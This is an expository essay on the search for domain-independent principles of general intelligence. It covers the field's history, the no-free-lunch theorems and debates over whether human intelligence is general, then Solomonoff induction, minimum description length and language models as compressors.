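# Artificial general intelligence research: the search for domain-independent principles of intelligence

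## What general intelligence research looks for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) research is the branch of artificial intelligence that aims to build machines that can learn or solve a wide range of tasks, including tasks their designers did not prepare them for. Researchers disagree about how wide the range must be. Some hold the stronger view that general intelligence rests on a small number of principles that do not depend on any one kind of problem, so a machine built on the right principles could learn chess, plumbing or organic chemistry without being redesigned for each.

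A principle of intelligence is a rule for learning, predicting or acting that mentions no particular problem domain. The evaluation function in a conventional chess program, a formula that turns a position into a score, is not such a rule. A simple one counts nine points for a queen, five for a rook and one for a pawn, and subtracts something for an exposed king. These numbers are knowledge of chess and are useless outside it. The rule "prefer the shortest explanation of the data", by contrast, is a principle of intelligence. For the sequence 2, 4, 8, 16, it favors "keep doubling" over the many longer formulas that fit the same four numbers but continue differently. The same rule applies, without rewording, to a table of planetary positions or a page of cipher. Although it is domain-independent, it still assumes that the world has short explanations to find.

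### Principle, architecture and knowledge

A principle of intelligence is a rule, and an architecture is a working arrangement of memories and processes that carries it out. Different architectures can carry out the same principle, such as preferring shorter explanations. One program might hold a thousand candidate explanations in memory and discard the longest as data arrive, while another might hold a single explanation and keep trying to shorten it. Knowledge is whatever the machine holds after running for a while, for example, that the tide comes in about twice a day.

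The distinction matters most when researchers interpret a machine's results. If programmers have loaded a system with facts, its good results may have nothing to do with the principle its designers credit. A system based on a sound principle can also perform poorly because its architecture is too slow.

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, is a founder of the field. In his online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated February 2026), he describes an AGI project as consisting of a theory in ordinary language, a model of the theory in mathematical or symbolic language, and a computer implementation of the model. He also sorts projects by what they try to reproduce from human intelligence: the structure of the brain, outward behaviour, the capability to solve practical problems, the collection of cognitive functions, or a general principle of rationality.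 The search for principles is therefore one of several research programmes. The difficulty with it, according to Wang, is that intelligence may have too many aspects for a single theory to explain.

### From the General Problem Solver to the AGI conferences

The programme is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. In August 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, produced the first mechanical proof of a theorem. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) point out in *In Pursuit of Mind*, their review of Newell's career, that everything in the program was specific to propositional logic. Its makers had little desire to keep writing a separate program for each task, and in 1957 they followed it with the General Problem Solver (GPS), a single system meant to work across many domains.

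*General Problem Solver (GPS)*, a short summary from the University of Texas, lists the parts of GPS. The user describes a problem as a set of states, a start state, a goal state, and operators that change one state into another. A procedure finds differences between the current state and the goal, and a table links each kind of difference to the operators that might reduce it. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The main difference between start and goal is that the largest disc is on the wrong peg. The table links this difference to the operator "move a disc", but the smaller discs are in the way, so GPS sets a subgoal of clearing them and treats it as a new problem of the same form. This method is called means–ends analysis.

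"Find the difference between where you are and where you want to be, and act to reduce it" is a principle in the full sense because it mentions no domain. GPS used knowledge in a general way, but people had to supply that knowledge by writing the operators and the table for each puzzle. It solved small, fully formal puzzles, but on realistic problems the number of possible operator sequences grew too fast for it to search effectively.

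Researchers therefore put more domain knowledge into their programs. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1983) listed the disputes that had divided the field, with rough dates for each. "Power versus generality" runs from 1965 to 1975 and ends in a shift in the tasks that people worked on; "toy versus real tasks" begins in 1975 and marks the move to applications. Newell warned that his dates were close to speculative and that he was a partisan in some of the disputes. Wang gives a similar account, in which mainstream AI turned to special-purpose solutions in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the general problem had proved so hard. He thinks the result was a set of loosely related subfields with no common foundation. He may be right, but for a long time only the specialists had results to show.

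Peter Voss, who was then building a prototype of his own, made an early attempt to restate the old aim. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) wrote that general intelligence consists of the "domain-independent skills necessary for acquiring a wide range of domain-specific knowledge". For Voss, a system shows general intelligence by gaining new skills and improving them, while already having many skills proves little. The learning has to go on without a teacher, serve changing goals, and build on what the system learned before. Voss remarks that when people choose and format the data for a program, the extra intelligence is in the people and not in the software, a criticism that also applies to the GPS table.

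Voss also admitted that generality can weaken performance at a single task. He argued that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would not have won if its designers had also wanted it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose illness.

Voss assumed that domain-independent skills exist, and cited human intelligence as proof that a general system can acquire specialised ones. Human intelligence does prove this, but it doesn't prove that the skills reduce to a few clean principles, because evolution could have produced the same breadth by accumulating special tricks. His engineering choices have held up less well. Voss thought the hardware of 2002 was adequate, wanted systems to learn through live interaction instead of training in batches, criticised the field's fixation on back-propagation (the standard method for adjusting a neural network's connections),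 and left language for later. The language models that now cover the widest range of tasks came from nearly the opposite choices.

Voss wrote his essay as a chapter for a book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, and the field took its name from that book. Its working title was "real AI", a term Goertzel had long used privately. *Who coined the term "AGI"?* recounts that he thought this too provocative and asked friends for alternatives around 2002. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". (On another occasion, Goertzel was less sure and said it might have been Voss.) The chapter Voss posted in August 2002 includes both terms in the forthcoming book's title, *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. The "G" also referred to psychology's g factor, the statistical factor that accounts for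 the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests. In the published volume, *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that they were naming a body of work that had never had a name.

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, coined the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on arms races. Goertzel knows of no earlier use. Legg came up with the term again a few years later, and Goertzel spread it.

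Goertzel recounted the community's history in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*. He said one motive was to attract money and collaborators to his own projects. In 2006 he and Bruce Klein, a futurist who handled the logistics, held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland. It was free to attend because the two of them, mostly Klein, paid for it, and around 40 researchers came. Goertzel found that many AI researchers had general-intelligence projects that they kept quiet about to protect their reputations. The first full conference followed in 2008 at the University of Memphis, and the series has run every year since. A journal edited by Wang began in 2009. Goertzel insisted that the conferences stay neutral between approaches, and they drew logicians, builders of cognitive architectures and followers of Ray Solomonoff's mathematical theory of prediction. The policy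 gave the field a shared goal but no shared method, and by Wang's account it still has not settled on a common objective or technology.

### Breadth and level

Deep learning spread the term beyond this small circle. After 2012, Wang writes, several large companies began to describe their results as steps towards AGI, and since ChatGPT many people have treated "AGI" and "large language model" as the same thing. Investors then put money into the pursuit of AGI. According to R&D World, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, told a Royal Society audience in October 2025 that society was placing "literally a trillion dollar bet" on AGI being close. By September 2026, OpenAI was saying that its new model might already qualify as AGI.

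Unlike a research aim, a company milestone needs a defined endpoint. Gubrud's 1997 definition suits such a milestone better than it suits the work of the people who revived his phrase. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. This sets a level, that of the human brain, and a practical test, whether the system can do the work in a person's place. Voss also required the ability to acquire knowledge, but he set no such level. He treated general intelligence as a matter of degree and thought the concept applied to animals, so a machine that learned as flexibly as a dog would have a fair amount of it by his account but fall far short of Gubrud's definition.

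The milestone has also blurred the distinction between how many kinds of task a system can handle and how well it handles them. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes how generality has become conflated with superhuman ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general, in that people could put almost any request to them, even though they were barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google concludes that AGI arrived with those models. Joscha Bach, one of the field's early members, says that it has not arrived, because a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first. Agüera y Arcas has breadth in mind, while Bach is concerned with how much a system must read to acquire it, which is closer to what Voss meant.

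Researchers have not settled how general a system must be. Goertzel concedes that no real system will ever be totally general, though one can be more general than another. Wang distinguishes several meanings of "general". Critics often attack the idea of a machine that solves every problem, but no AGI researcher has proposed one. Some people instead require a system to solve every problem that humans can solve. Others require it to solve every problem that a computer could in principle solve, which is the meaning behind AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that no computer can run. Wang himself takes the most modest view, that a general system can try any problem it can represent, with no guarantee of success.

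### A robot in a maze

Most of the candidate principles use a common vocabulary, which can be illustrated by a robot looking for a charging point in an unfamiliar maze. The agent is whatever makes the choices, in this case the robot's control program. The environment is everything the agent acts on and gets information from, including the walls, the charger and the robot's own wheels, which may slip. At each step the agent picks an action, such as moving north, and the environment returns an observation, such as a wall ahead, and a numerical reward. If each move subtracts 1 point and reaching the charger adds 100, a route of 12 moves totals 88 points and a route of 30 moves totals 70. An agent that maximises total reward will therefore look for short routes without a separate instruction to hurry.

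A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed so far. "Keep your right hand on the wall" is a policy that works well in any maze whose walls are all connected. But if the charger stands among blocks that do not touch the outer wall, the robot may circle forever without reaching it.

That weakness comes from an assumption about mazes that somebody made before the robot moved. A learner's prior is the set of assumptions it has before it sees any data. Suppose the maze has ten doors, each open or shut, so there are 1,024 possible layouts. The prior can then be stated exactly by giving each layout a probability. Suppose the robot has found the first nine doors open, which leaves two possible layouts. If the prior made all 1,024 layouts equally likely, those two are still equally likely, and the robot has learned nothing about the tenth door. If the prior gave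 extra weight to layouts with a short description, such as "all doors open", then the tenth door is probably open too, given the same data.

Generalisation means applying what has been learned to new cases, and it comes in degrees. A robot with a stored map of a maze can start from a new corner of that maze, while one with a good method for making maps can cope with a new maze. Neither the map nor the method helps when the task changes to sorting laundry, but a principle of intelligence is supposed to cover that change as well.

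### Three questions for a candidate principle

A proposed principle of intelligence should be stated exactly enough to specify what a machine should do, or at least what would count as doing it better. "Intelligence is adaptation" is too vague, because two people could build quite different machines from it and each claim to have followed it. In Wang's terms, the theory needs a model.

Researchers also ask whether a real computer can carry out a proposed rule for intelligence. Some rules are exact but require more computation than any machine could ever perform. Such a rule can serve as an ideal against which to compare working systems, but those systems run on approximations, and the approximations then need explaining.

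Another question is whether a proposed principle predicts anything that could turn out false. The right-hand rule predicts that the robot will reach the charger in one kind of maze but may miss it in another, and anyone with a robot can check this. The rule does well on all three questions but is no use outside mazes, so doing well on them does not make a rule general. "Intelligent agents adapt to their environment" is harder to prove false, because someone can describe almost anything the robot does as adaptation afterwards.

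## Why every general learner needs assumptions about the world

The right-hand rule fails in some mazes because it assumes that the walls connect. Learning algorithms, which are rules for turning a set of examples into predictions about new cases, also depend on assumptions. David Wolpert proved in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) that if every possible problem counts equally, all learning algorithms do equally well on average on cases outside their examples. Without assumptions about which problems are more likely, there is therefore no reason to expect one algorithm to outperform another. Wolpert and William Macready published a counterpart for search algorithms in 1997, and the two results are known as the no-free-lunch theorems.

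### Eight functions and one unseen input

The smallest useful case has three inputs, A, B and C, and a function that labels each of them 0 or 1. There are eight such functions. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. Whatever labels it sees, two of the eight functions match them, one that labels C 0 and one that labels C 1. The table compares a learner that repeats B's label with one that reverses it.

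| Labels seen (A, B) | Functions still possible (A, B, C) | "Repeat B" guesses | "Reverse B" guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000 or 001 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 010 or 011 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 100 or 101 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 110 or 111 | 1 | 0 |

Each guess is right for one of the two remaining functions and wrong for the other, so both learners are right for four of the eight functions. Any other learner gets the same score, because it also has to guess 0 or 1 in each row. Likewise, the robot that gave every layout of ten doors the same probability learned nothing about the tenth door from finding the other nine open.

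Now suppose the constant functions, 000 and 111, are each three times as likely as any of the other six. The learner that repeats B's label is then right two-thirds of the time, and the learner that predicts the opposite is right one-third of the time. If the alternating functions, 010 and 101, are three times as likely instead, the two scores swap.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, calculates an algorithm's performance by multiplying its score on each function by that function's probability, P(f), and adding up the results. The scores depend only on the algorithm and the probabilities only on the world, so performance depends on how well the algorithm scores on the more probable functions. Wolpert therefore rejects the common reply to the theorems that real problems are obviously not all equally likely. An uneven distribution can favour either of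 two learners, so anyone who prefers one has to argue for a distribution that suits it.

The exact tie also requires that the score count only unseen cases and that each prediction be either right or wrong. In a working paper, Wolpert noted that other scoring rules can break the tie. If the penalty is the square of the error, a learner that always answers 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.25 in the eight-function case, compared with 0.5 for a learner that answers 0 or 1. The first learner does better by hedging, without having learned anything about C.

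A search algorithm tries to find a good value of an unknown function by choosing which input to try next. Suppose there are three boxes, each with or without a prize, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. Whatever order a searcher opens them in, it finds its first prize in the first box it opens in four arrangements, in the second box in two, and in the third in one, and the remaining arrangement has no prize. Wolpert's own example is an algorithm that looks for a low point by moving downhill. On average over all possible landscapes, it does no better than one that moves uphill.

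The theorems also apply to how researchers choose between methods. In cross-validation, they hold back part of the data, test each method on it, and keep the method that predicts it best. Wolpert imagines a scientist who keeps the worst method instead. Averaged over all functions, this "anti-cross-validation" does as well as cross-validation. Wolpert admits that it is difficult to produce real cases where it does better, and he can't imagine a scientist who would prefer it. But he writes that nobody has formalised the assumption that would justify preferring cross-validation.

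### What remains without equal weighting

The no-free-lunch theorems give equal weight to every possible way of labelling the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, object that this makes every unseen label a coin toss, so the theorems compare learners in a universe where learning is impossible. Wolpert had argued that anyone who favours an algorithm must show that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must justify the uniform distribution, and that he has not done so.

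Their objection counts against the claim that all algorithms are equally good, but not against a weaker result that requires no weighting. For any rule that takes only data and returns predictions, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other rule does well. For example, if a program always outputs a prediction for the next digit of a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can build a sequence by running the program and, at each step, writing down the digit it did not predict. The program is wrong at every step, but the sequence is computable, and a second program with this recipe built in would predict every digit correctly.

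Sterkenburg and Grünwald also point out that many standard algorithms need both data and a model, which is a set of hypotheses that somebody has chosen for the problem. Their guarantees are relative to that choice, so a method can be generic while its assumptions change from job to job. This does not remove the difficulty for a general machine. People wrote the operators for the General Problem Solver, but a machine without such help has to choose its own models. The whole machine, including the part that chooses, is then again a rule from data to predictions, and the weaker result applies to it.

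Even a domain-independent principle of intelligence therefore depends on assumptions. It may contain no facts about chess or plumbing, but it is general only over the worlds its prior favours. How much this limits the search for such principles depends on whether one prior suits most of the problems that come up in practice.

### The structure that real problems share

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that a general learner can rely on one assumption, a preference for data with short descriptions. They measure this by Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program in a fixed programming language that outputs x. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has a tiny K because a one-line program can print it. Most strings have no such program, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. There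 are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 binary digits but fewer than 2^980 binary programs of 979 digits or fewer, so fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by 21 or more digits.

Equal weighting therefore puts nearly all the weight on data with no pattern to find. Goldblum and colleagues use this fact to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem, which states that if the labels are random, then with high probability no classifier of limited size does appreciably better than chance on a large enough dataset. Real datasets are different. The team trained neural networks on tables and images and used the networks to compress the labels. For most of the datasets, the compressed labels and the description of the network together took far less space than a plain list of the labels.

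Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether a learner built for one domain would work in another. They used convolutional networks, which are designed for images and built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. They took tables from areas such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column, and trained the networks on these pictures. The networks predicted well on new rows, even though neighbouring pixels no longer had any special connection. A mathematical bound based only on the simplicity of the learned solutions accounted for most of that performance.

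Language models also tend to assign higher probability to simpler sequences. The researchers generated number sequences from formulas built out of the number 2, the position i, and three arithmetic operations; (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, and the bias towards simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of the model. GPT-3 might have learned this bias from its training text, so the researchers also tested untrained GPT-2 models with random weights. These also produced repetitive sequences far more often than irregular ones.

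None of this refutes Wolpert, who had already answered an earlier argument from short programs by pointing out that a preference for them is itself a prior. But the results are fairly good evidence about which prior works in the actual world, since a network built for images could easily have failed on airline delays. They probably overstate how orderly the world is, because people tend to collect and publish datasets whose labels they expect to be predictable. A network's preference also differs slightly from a preference for low K. Goldblum and colleagues note that a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, spends a bounded amount of computation on each input and so cannot run many short programs that would generalise well. Solomonoff's formal simplicity prior covers all of those programs, but no computer can calculate it.

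### Is human intelligence general?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, thinks the need for assumptions invalidates the whole concept of general intelligence. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that Meta preferred the name "advanced machine intelligence" because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized". He put it more bluntly on a podcast in late 2025, when he was leaving Meta. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people's sense of their own generality is an illusion. As an example, he said that people are bad at chess because they lack the memory to search the tree of possible moves.

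Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted the lesson of the no-free-lunch theorems that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he called a system general if its architecture can, "in the Turing Machine sense", learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He counted brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He added that although Magnus Carlsen may not play perfect chess, it is remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, science and the 747.

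Read literally, the Turing-machine argument fails because for any program that predicts sequences, there is a computable sequence that contradicts every prediction it makes. No amount of time or data will therefore let a single program learn to predict every computable sequence. The argument does better with tasks that a teacher can spell out, since a person with enough paper can follow any program step by step. But an ordinary laptop with enough memory can do the same, and nobody thinks that makes it intelligent. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is a stronger argument. If minds shaped by one way of life could produce aircraft, then the assumptions built into human minds suit far more than the conditions they evolved in.

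LeCun and three co-authors replied in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They define universal intelligence as acting well in every computable environment, and general intelligence, in Hassabis's sense, as adapting to any computable task given enough time and resources. They deny having confused the two and maintain that humans have neither. They argue that people's finite memory, time and attention limit them to a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that people think their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

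However, almost all possible functions are patternless, so counting the ones people can't learn reveals little about the problems people meet. Chess and echolocation are better examples because they are real, structured tasks, and computers easily beat us at chess and bats at echolocation. But they only show that human generality has limits, and not everyone thinks a concept needs exact boundaries. According to an argument summarised in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, humans are the paradigm case of general intelligence.

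Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills, rather than by a list of things it can already do, because such a list would never end. They also expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, and think that different AIs should fold proteins and do laundry. Their evidence includes AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, whose accuracy depended on training and design choices specific to proteins.

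Goldfeder and colleagues support this with an argument from finite energy. If a system spreads its effort over infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero. That follows only if work on one task contributes nothing to the others, and the experiments with tables and image networks suggest that tasks share a good deal. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several related tasks together can help, but they also cite cases where tasks interfere with each other. The no-free-lunch theorems don't show how often each happens in practice. Superhuman adaptable intelligence covers every task humans can do and others they can't, so it is broader than many definitions of AGI. LeCun and Hassabis disagree here mostly about the word "general" and whether a single system should do all the work.

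LeCun has since described intelligence as what someone shows by solving a new problem without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. Such a solver would still need assumptions about the world, which come from evolution in an animal and from design in a machine.

### How far the formal impossibility results reach

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) tries to prove formally that generality is relative. His framework defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. To qualify, an agent must satisfy nine axioms, including breadth, adaptation to new tasks, transfer from old tasks, and robustness. Breadth means reaching a set score on all but a small share of the tasks.

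The central theorem is that the same agent can count as an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. Majumdar proves this by taking a task the agent does well and one it does badly, and putting all the probability first on one and then on the other. The result is true but of limited interest, since few people would call either distribution a test of generality. A related theorem is that an agent's average score under the worst possible distribution equals its score on its worst task, so an agent that fails at any task will fail under some distribution.

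Majumdar's proof doesn't support his further claim that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy the property. The proof moves probability onto a task the agent fails, and the amount moved has to exceed the tolerated failure rate. If the definition allows 5% failures, an agent that currently fails at nothing keeps the property until more than 5% of the probability has moved to tasks it fails. Only an agent already close to the limit is fragile in the way he describes. The proof that universal robustness is impossible has a similar fault, because it works only when the tolerated failure rate is zero.

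Majumdar's most ambitious result is that no program can correctly certify which agents are AGIs, and so no agent can certify itself. It relies on Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide, for every possible program, a non-trivial question about what that program computes. Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's agents have fixed budgets. With a finite set of tasks and a limit on steps, a tester can run the agent on every task and check the results. Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a method that works for all programs, so it may still be possible to prove that a particular program is an AGI. Majumdar concludes that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly designs a better successor, is ill-posed if it depends on such certificates. But a system could instead compare its successors on sampled tasks, as human developers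 do.

These theorems do not affect most practical claims of generality. A claim such as "The system completed 90% of tasks drawn at random from this list, with an hour for each" specifies the tasks, the distribution, the measure and the budget, and a random sample of 1,000 tasks would be enough to estimate the success rate to within about three percentage points. Majumdar's complaint is fair when someone calls a system an AGI without specifying any of these. It also applies to superhuman adaptable intelligence, because how fast a system learns depends on the tasks used to test it, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open which tasks count as useful.

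## Prediction as compression

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for short descriptions into a complete method of prediction. The argument behind it is that a short program is unlikely to fit a lot of data by coincidence. Suppose a program of 30 binary digits prints exactly the 1,000 binary digits that a learner has seen so far. If the data came from tossing a fair coin, the chance that any program so short would fit them is less than 2^−969, so the learner can safely conclude that the data have a pattern. A program that lists the 1,000 digits also fits, but such a program exists for any data, so its fit is no evidence of a pattern. In *Marcus Hutter*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hutter complains of complex models that "explain everything but predict nothing".

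This argument does not show that the pattern will continue. The programs "alternate 0 and 1 forever" and "alternate for 1,000 digits, then print only 1s" are both short, and both fit the first 1,000 digits. Solomonoff proposed keeping every program that fits and giving more weight to the shorter ones.

### Weighing every program

Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, so it depends on the computer that runs the program. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, which uses a fixed universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The definition also requires programs to be self-delimiting, meaning the machine can detect where each one ends.

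Solomonoff's prior uses all the programs that fit, not just the shortest. It gives a string x the value

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p in binary digits and the sum runs over every p whose output begins with x. The weight 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the chance of producing p by tossing a coin for each digit. M(x) is therefore the chance that a universal machine, fed with coin tosses, prints something that starts with x. The probability that the digit a comes next is M(xa) divided by M(x).

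Suppose that only three programs fit the sequence 010101, with the lengths in this table.

| Program | Length | Weight | Share after 010101 | Next digit | Share after a further 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate 0 and 1 forever | 4 | 1/16 | 84% | 0 | 94% |
| Alternate for six digits, then print only 1s | 7 | 1/128 | 11% | 1 | 0% |
| Alternate for seven digits, then print only 0s | 8 | 1/256 | 5% | 0 | 6% |

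In units of 1/256, the weights are 16, 2 and 1, which add up to 19. Programs with 17 of the 19 units print 0 as the seventh digit, so the predicted probability of a 0 is 89%. If a 0 arrives, the program that switches to 1s is eliminated, the other two keep their 17 units, and the predicted probability that the eighth digit is a 1 is 94%. If a 1 arrives, only the program that switches to 1s remains. Because a wrong prediction eliminates a program, nobody has to decide in advance when to give up on a hypothesis.

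### What the convergence theorem promises

Solomonoff proved that these predictions quickly approach the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound in terms of K(μ), the length of the shortest program for the true source μ. The expected squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities at each step, summed over an infinite sequence, is at most K(μ) × ln 2, or about 0.69 K(μ).

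For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the total expected squared error is therefore at most 693. A predictor that gives a 1 a 60% chance when the true chance is 50% has a squared error of 0.02, because it is off by 0.1 for both 0 and 1. On average, it can be that far off at most about 35,000 times in infinitely many predictions.

The reason is easiest to see when the source is deterministic. Suppose its shortest program has N digits, and the learner always predicts whichever digit has more weight. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at no more than 1, and the true program's weight of 2^(−N) is never eliminated, so the learner makes fewer than N mistakes.

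The theorem puts no limit on when the mistakes can occur. A source that alternates between 0 and 1 for a billion digits and then prints only 1s has a short program, and Solomonoff's predictor will assign a high probability to the wrong digit at the switch. The bound is also of little use for very complicated sources. If the shortest program has a billion digits, the learner may make almost a billion mistakes. If the source is a fair coin, the predictions approach 50% and stay there.

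No computer can calculate M. Adding up the weights requires knowing which programs will eventually print x, and some programs run forever without printing anything. The theorem also implies this, because it limits the number of mistakes on any computable sequence, whereas every computable predictor is wrong at every step of some computable sequence. In practice, researchers limit the length and running time of the programs, which makes the sum finite but gives up the full guarantee.

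The prior also depends on the machine. For any two universal machines, K(x) differs by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. The constant does not depend on x, so it matters less as data accumulate, but with little data it can determine the prediction. If another machine had a built-in instruction for "alternate for six digits, then print only 1s", and this swapped the program lengths 4 and 7 in the table, the predicted chance of a 1 after 010101 would be 84%.

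Which of two short strings is more random depends on the choice of machine. A translator between two machines can easily be longer than a ten-digit string, so a suitable machine would rank 0101010101 as more random than 1001011100. Finzi and colleagues' claim that there is an objective sense in which 1001011100 is more random is therefore too strong. Researchers usually, and sensibly, choose a machine that looks natural to them, but Wolpert's question of why the world should suit a particular prior then applies to the machine.

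### Description lengths that a computer can calculate

In 1978 Jorma Rissanen proposed minimum description length (MDL), which replaces the set of all programs with a set of models that somebody has chosen. The usual two-part version picks the model M with the smallest total

L(M, D) = L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe the data D with the model's help. Take 1,000 binary digits, of which 900 are 1s. A plain list takes 1,000 bits. The model "each digit is a 1 with probability 0.9" brings this down to about 469 bits, plus perhaps 10 to state the model. A model that stores every digit leaves nothing further to describe but costs 1,000 bits itself. MDL therefore penalises memorising without a separate rule against it. The price is that somebody has to choose the models and the code for describing them.

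The length of a file compressed with ordinary software can also substitute for K. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) surveys such methods, including the normalised compression distance, which treats two files as similar if they take up less space compressed together than separately. If two texts compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 550 together, the distance is (550 − 400) / 500, or 0.3. For unrelated texts it is close to 1. A program can sort documents this way without training, though it detects only patterns that its compressor can exploit.

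Language models compress text well because they are trained to predict it. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the best code for a message takes −log2 P bits, where P is the probability that a model assigns to the message. A letter with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and a letter with a probability of 1/8 takes 3. Language models are trained to minimise log loss, which is the same quantity averaged over the text. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) describes reducing this loss and reducing the expected message length as "fundamentally equivalent". Arithmetic coding produces the compressed file, which a receiver with the same model can decode exactly.

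The receiver needs the model to decode the file, so the model's size should count toward the compressed size. A network with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it can't reduce the total for a one-gigabyte file, however well it predicts. The Hutter Prize, which Hutter founded in 2006, rewards people for compressing a file of Wikipedia text further than before, and the size of the decompression program counts toward the result. According to *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025), the prize's premise is that the ability to compress is equivalent to intelligence. *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (2026) describes a newer contest for general-purpose compressors, with a memory limit of 8 gigabytes.

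In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues compressed images and audio with large language models that had been trained on text. The models were competitive with standard compressors as long as the researchers ignored the models' size. Once they counted it, the best model size depended on how much data there was to compress.

Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers*, followed this up with smaller networks. These consistently beat standard compressors, including ones designed for a single kind of data, even when their parameters were counted as part of the compressed size. But they generally did poorly on kinds of data absent from their training. Training a network to compress therefore does not automatically produce a general compressor, and the large models probably owe much of their breadth to their size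 and varied training data.

### Training networks on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to bring networks closer to Solomonoff's ideal by changing the training data. They generated random programs in BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions, and ran each for up to 1,000 steps. They then trained networks to predict the programs' outputs, which were at most 256 symbols long. In principle, a network that predicted such outputs perfectly would approach Solomonoff's predictions as the limits on the programs were loosened.

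Larger networks predicted better, and transformers trained only on random programs became somewhat more accurate on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. In a separate experiment with a simpler class of sources, for which an optimal predictor exists, the largest transformer matched that predictor. But when the researchers lengthened the sequences to 1,024 symbols, transformers failed, and an older type of network, the LSTM, did better. Almost no random program will print anything like the works of Shakespeare, so a network trained on their output may also train mostly on patterns that nobody cares about.

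Training never reaches the ideal exactly. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in their review *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, left open how much of the guarantee still holds when training is imperfect. Li and Teng (2026) have since answered this in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. If a network's average log loss is η bits worse than the ideal, its total squared error, averaged over all sources and weighted by the prior, is at most 0.69η higher. For a single source μ, however, the extra error can be of the order of η × 2^K(μ), which grows exponentially with the source's complexity K(μ).

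Li and Teng's proof relies on rare openings. Suppose an opening has a one-in-a-million chance under the ideal predictor, and a network makes its next 10,000 predictions after it by tossing a coin. This adds at most 0.01 bits to the average loss, which a developer would hardly notice. But on a predictable source that always starts with this opening, it adds 5,000 to the total squared error. A model can therefore have an excellent average score and still be useless at a rare task. Li and Teng suggest giving important but rare kinds of task a larger share of the training data, since the guarantee for them improves with that share.

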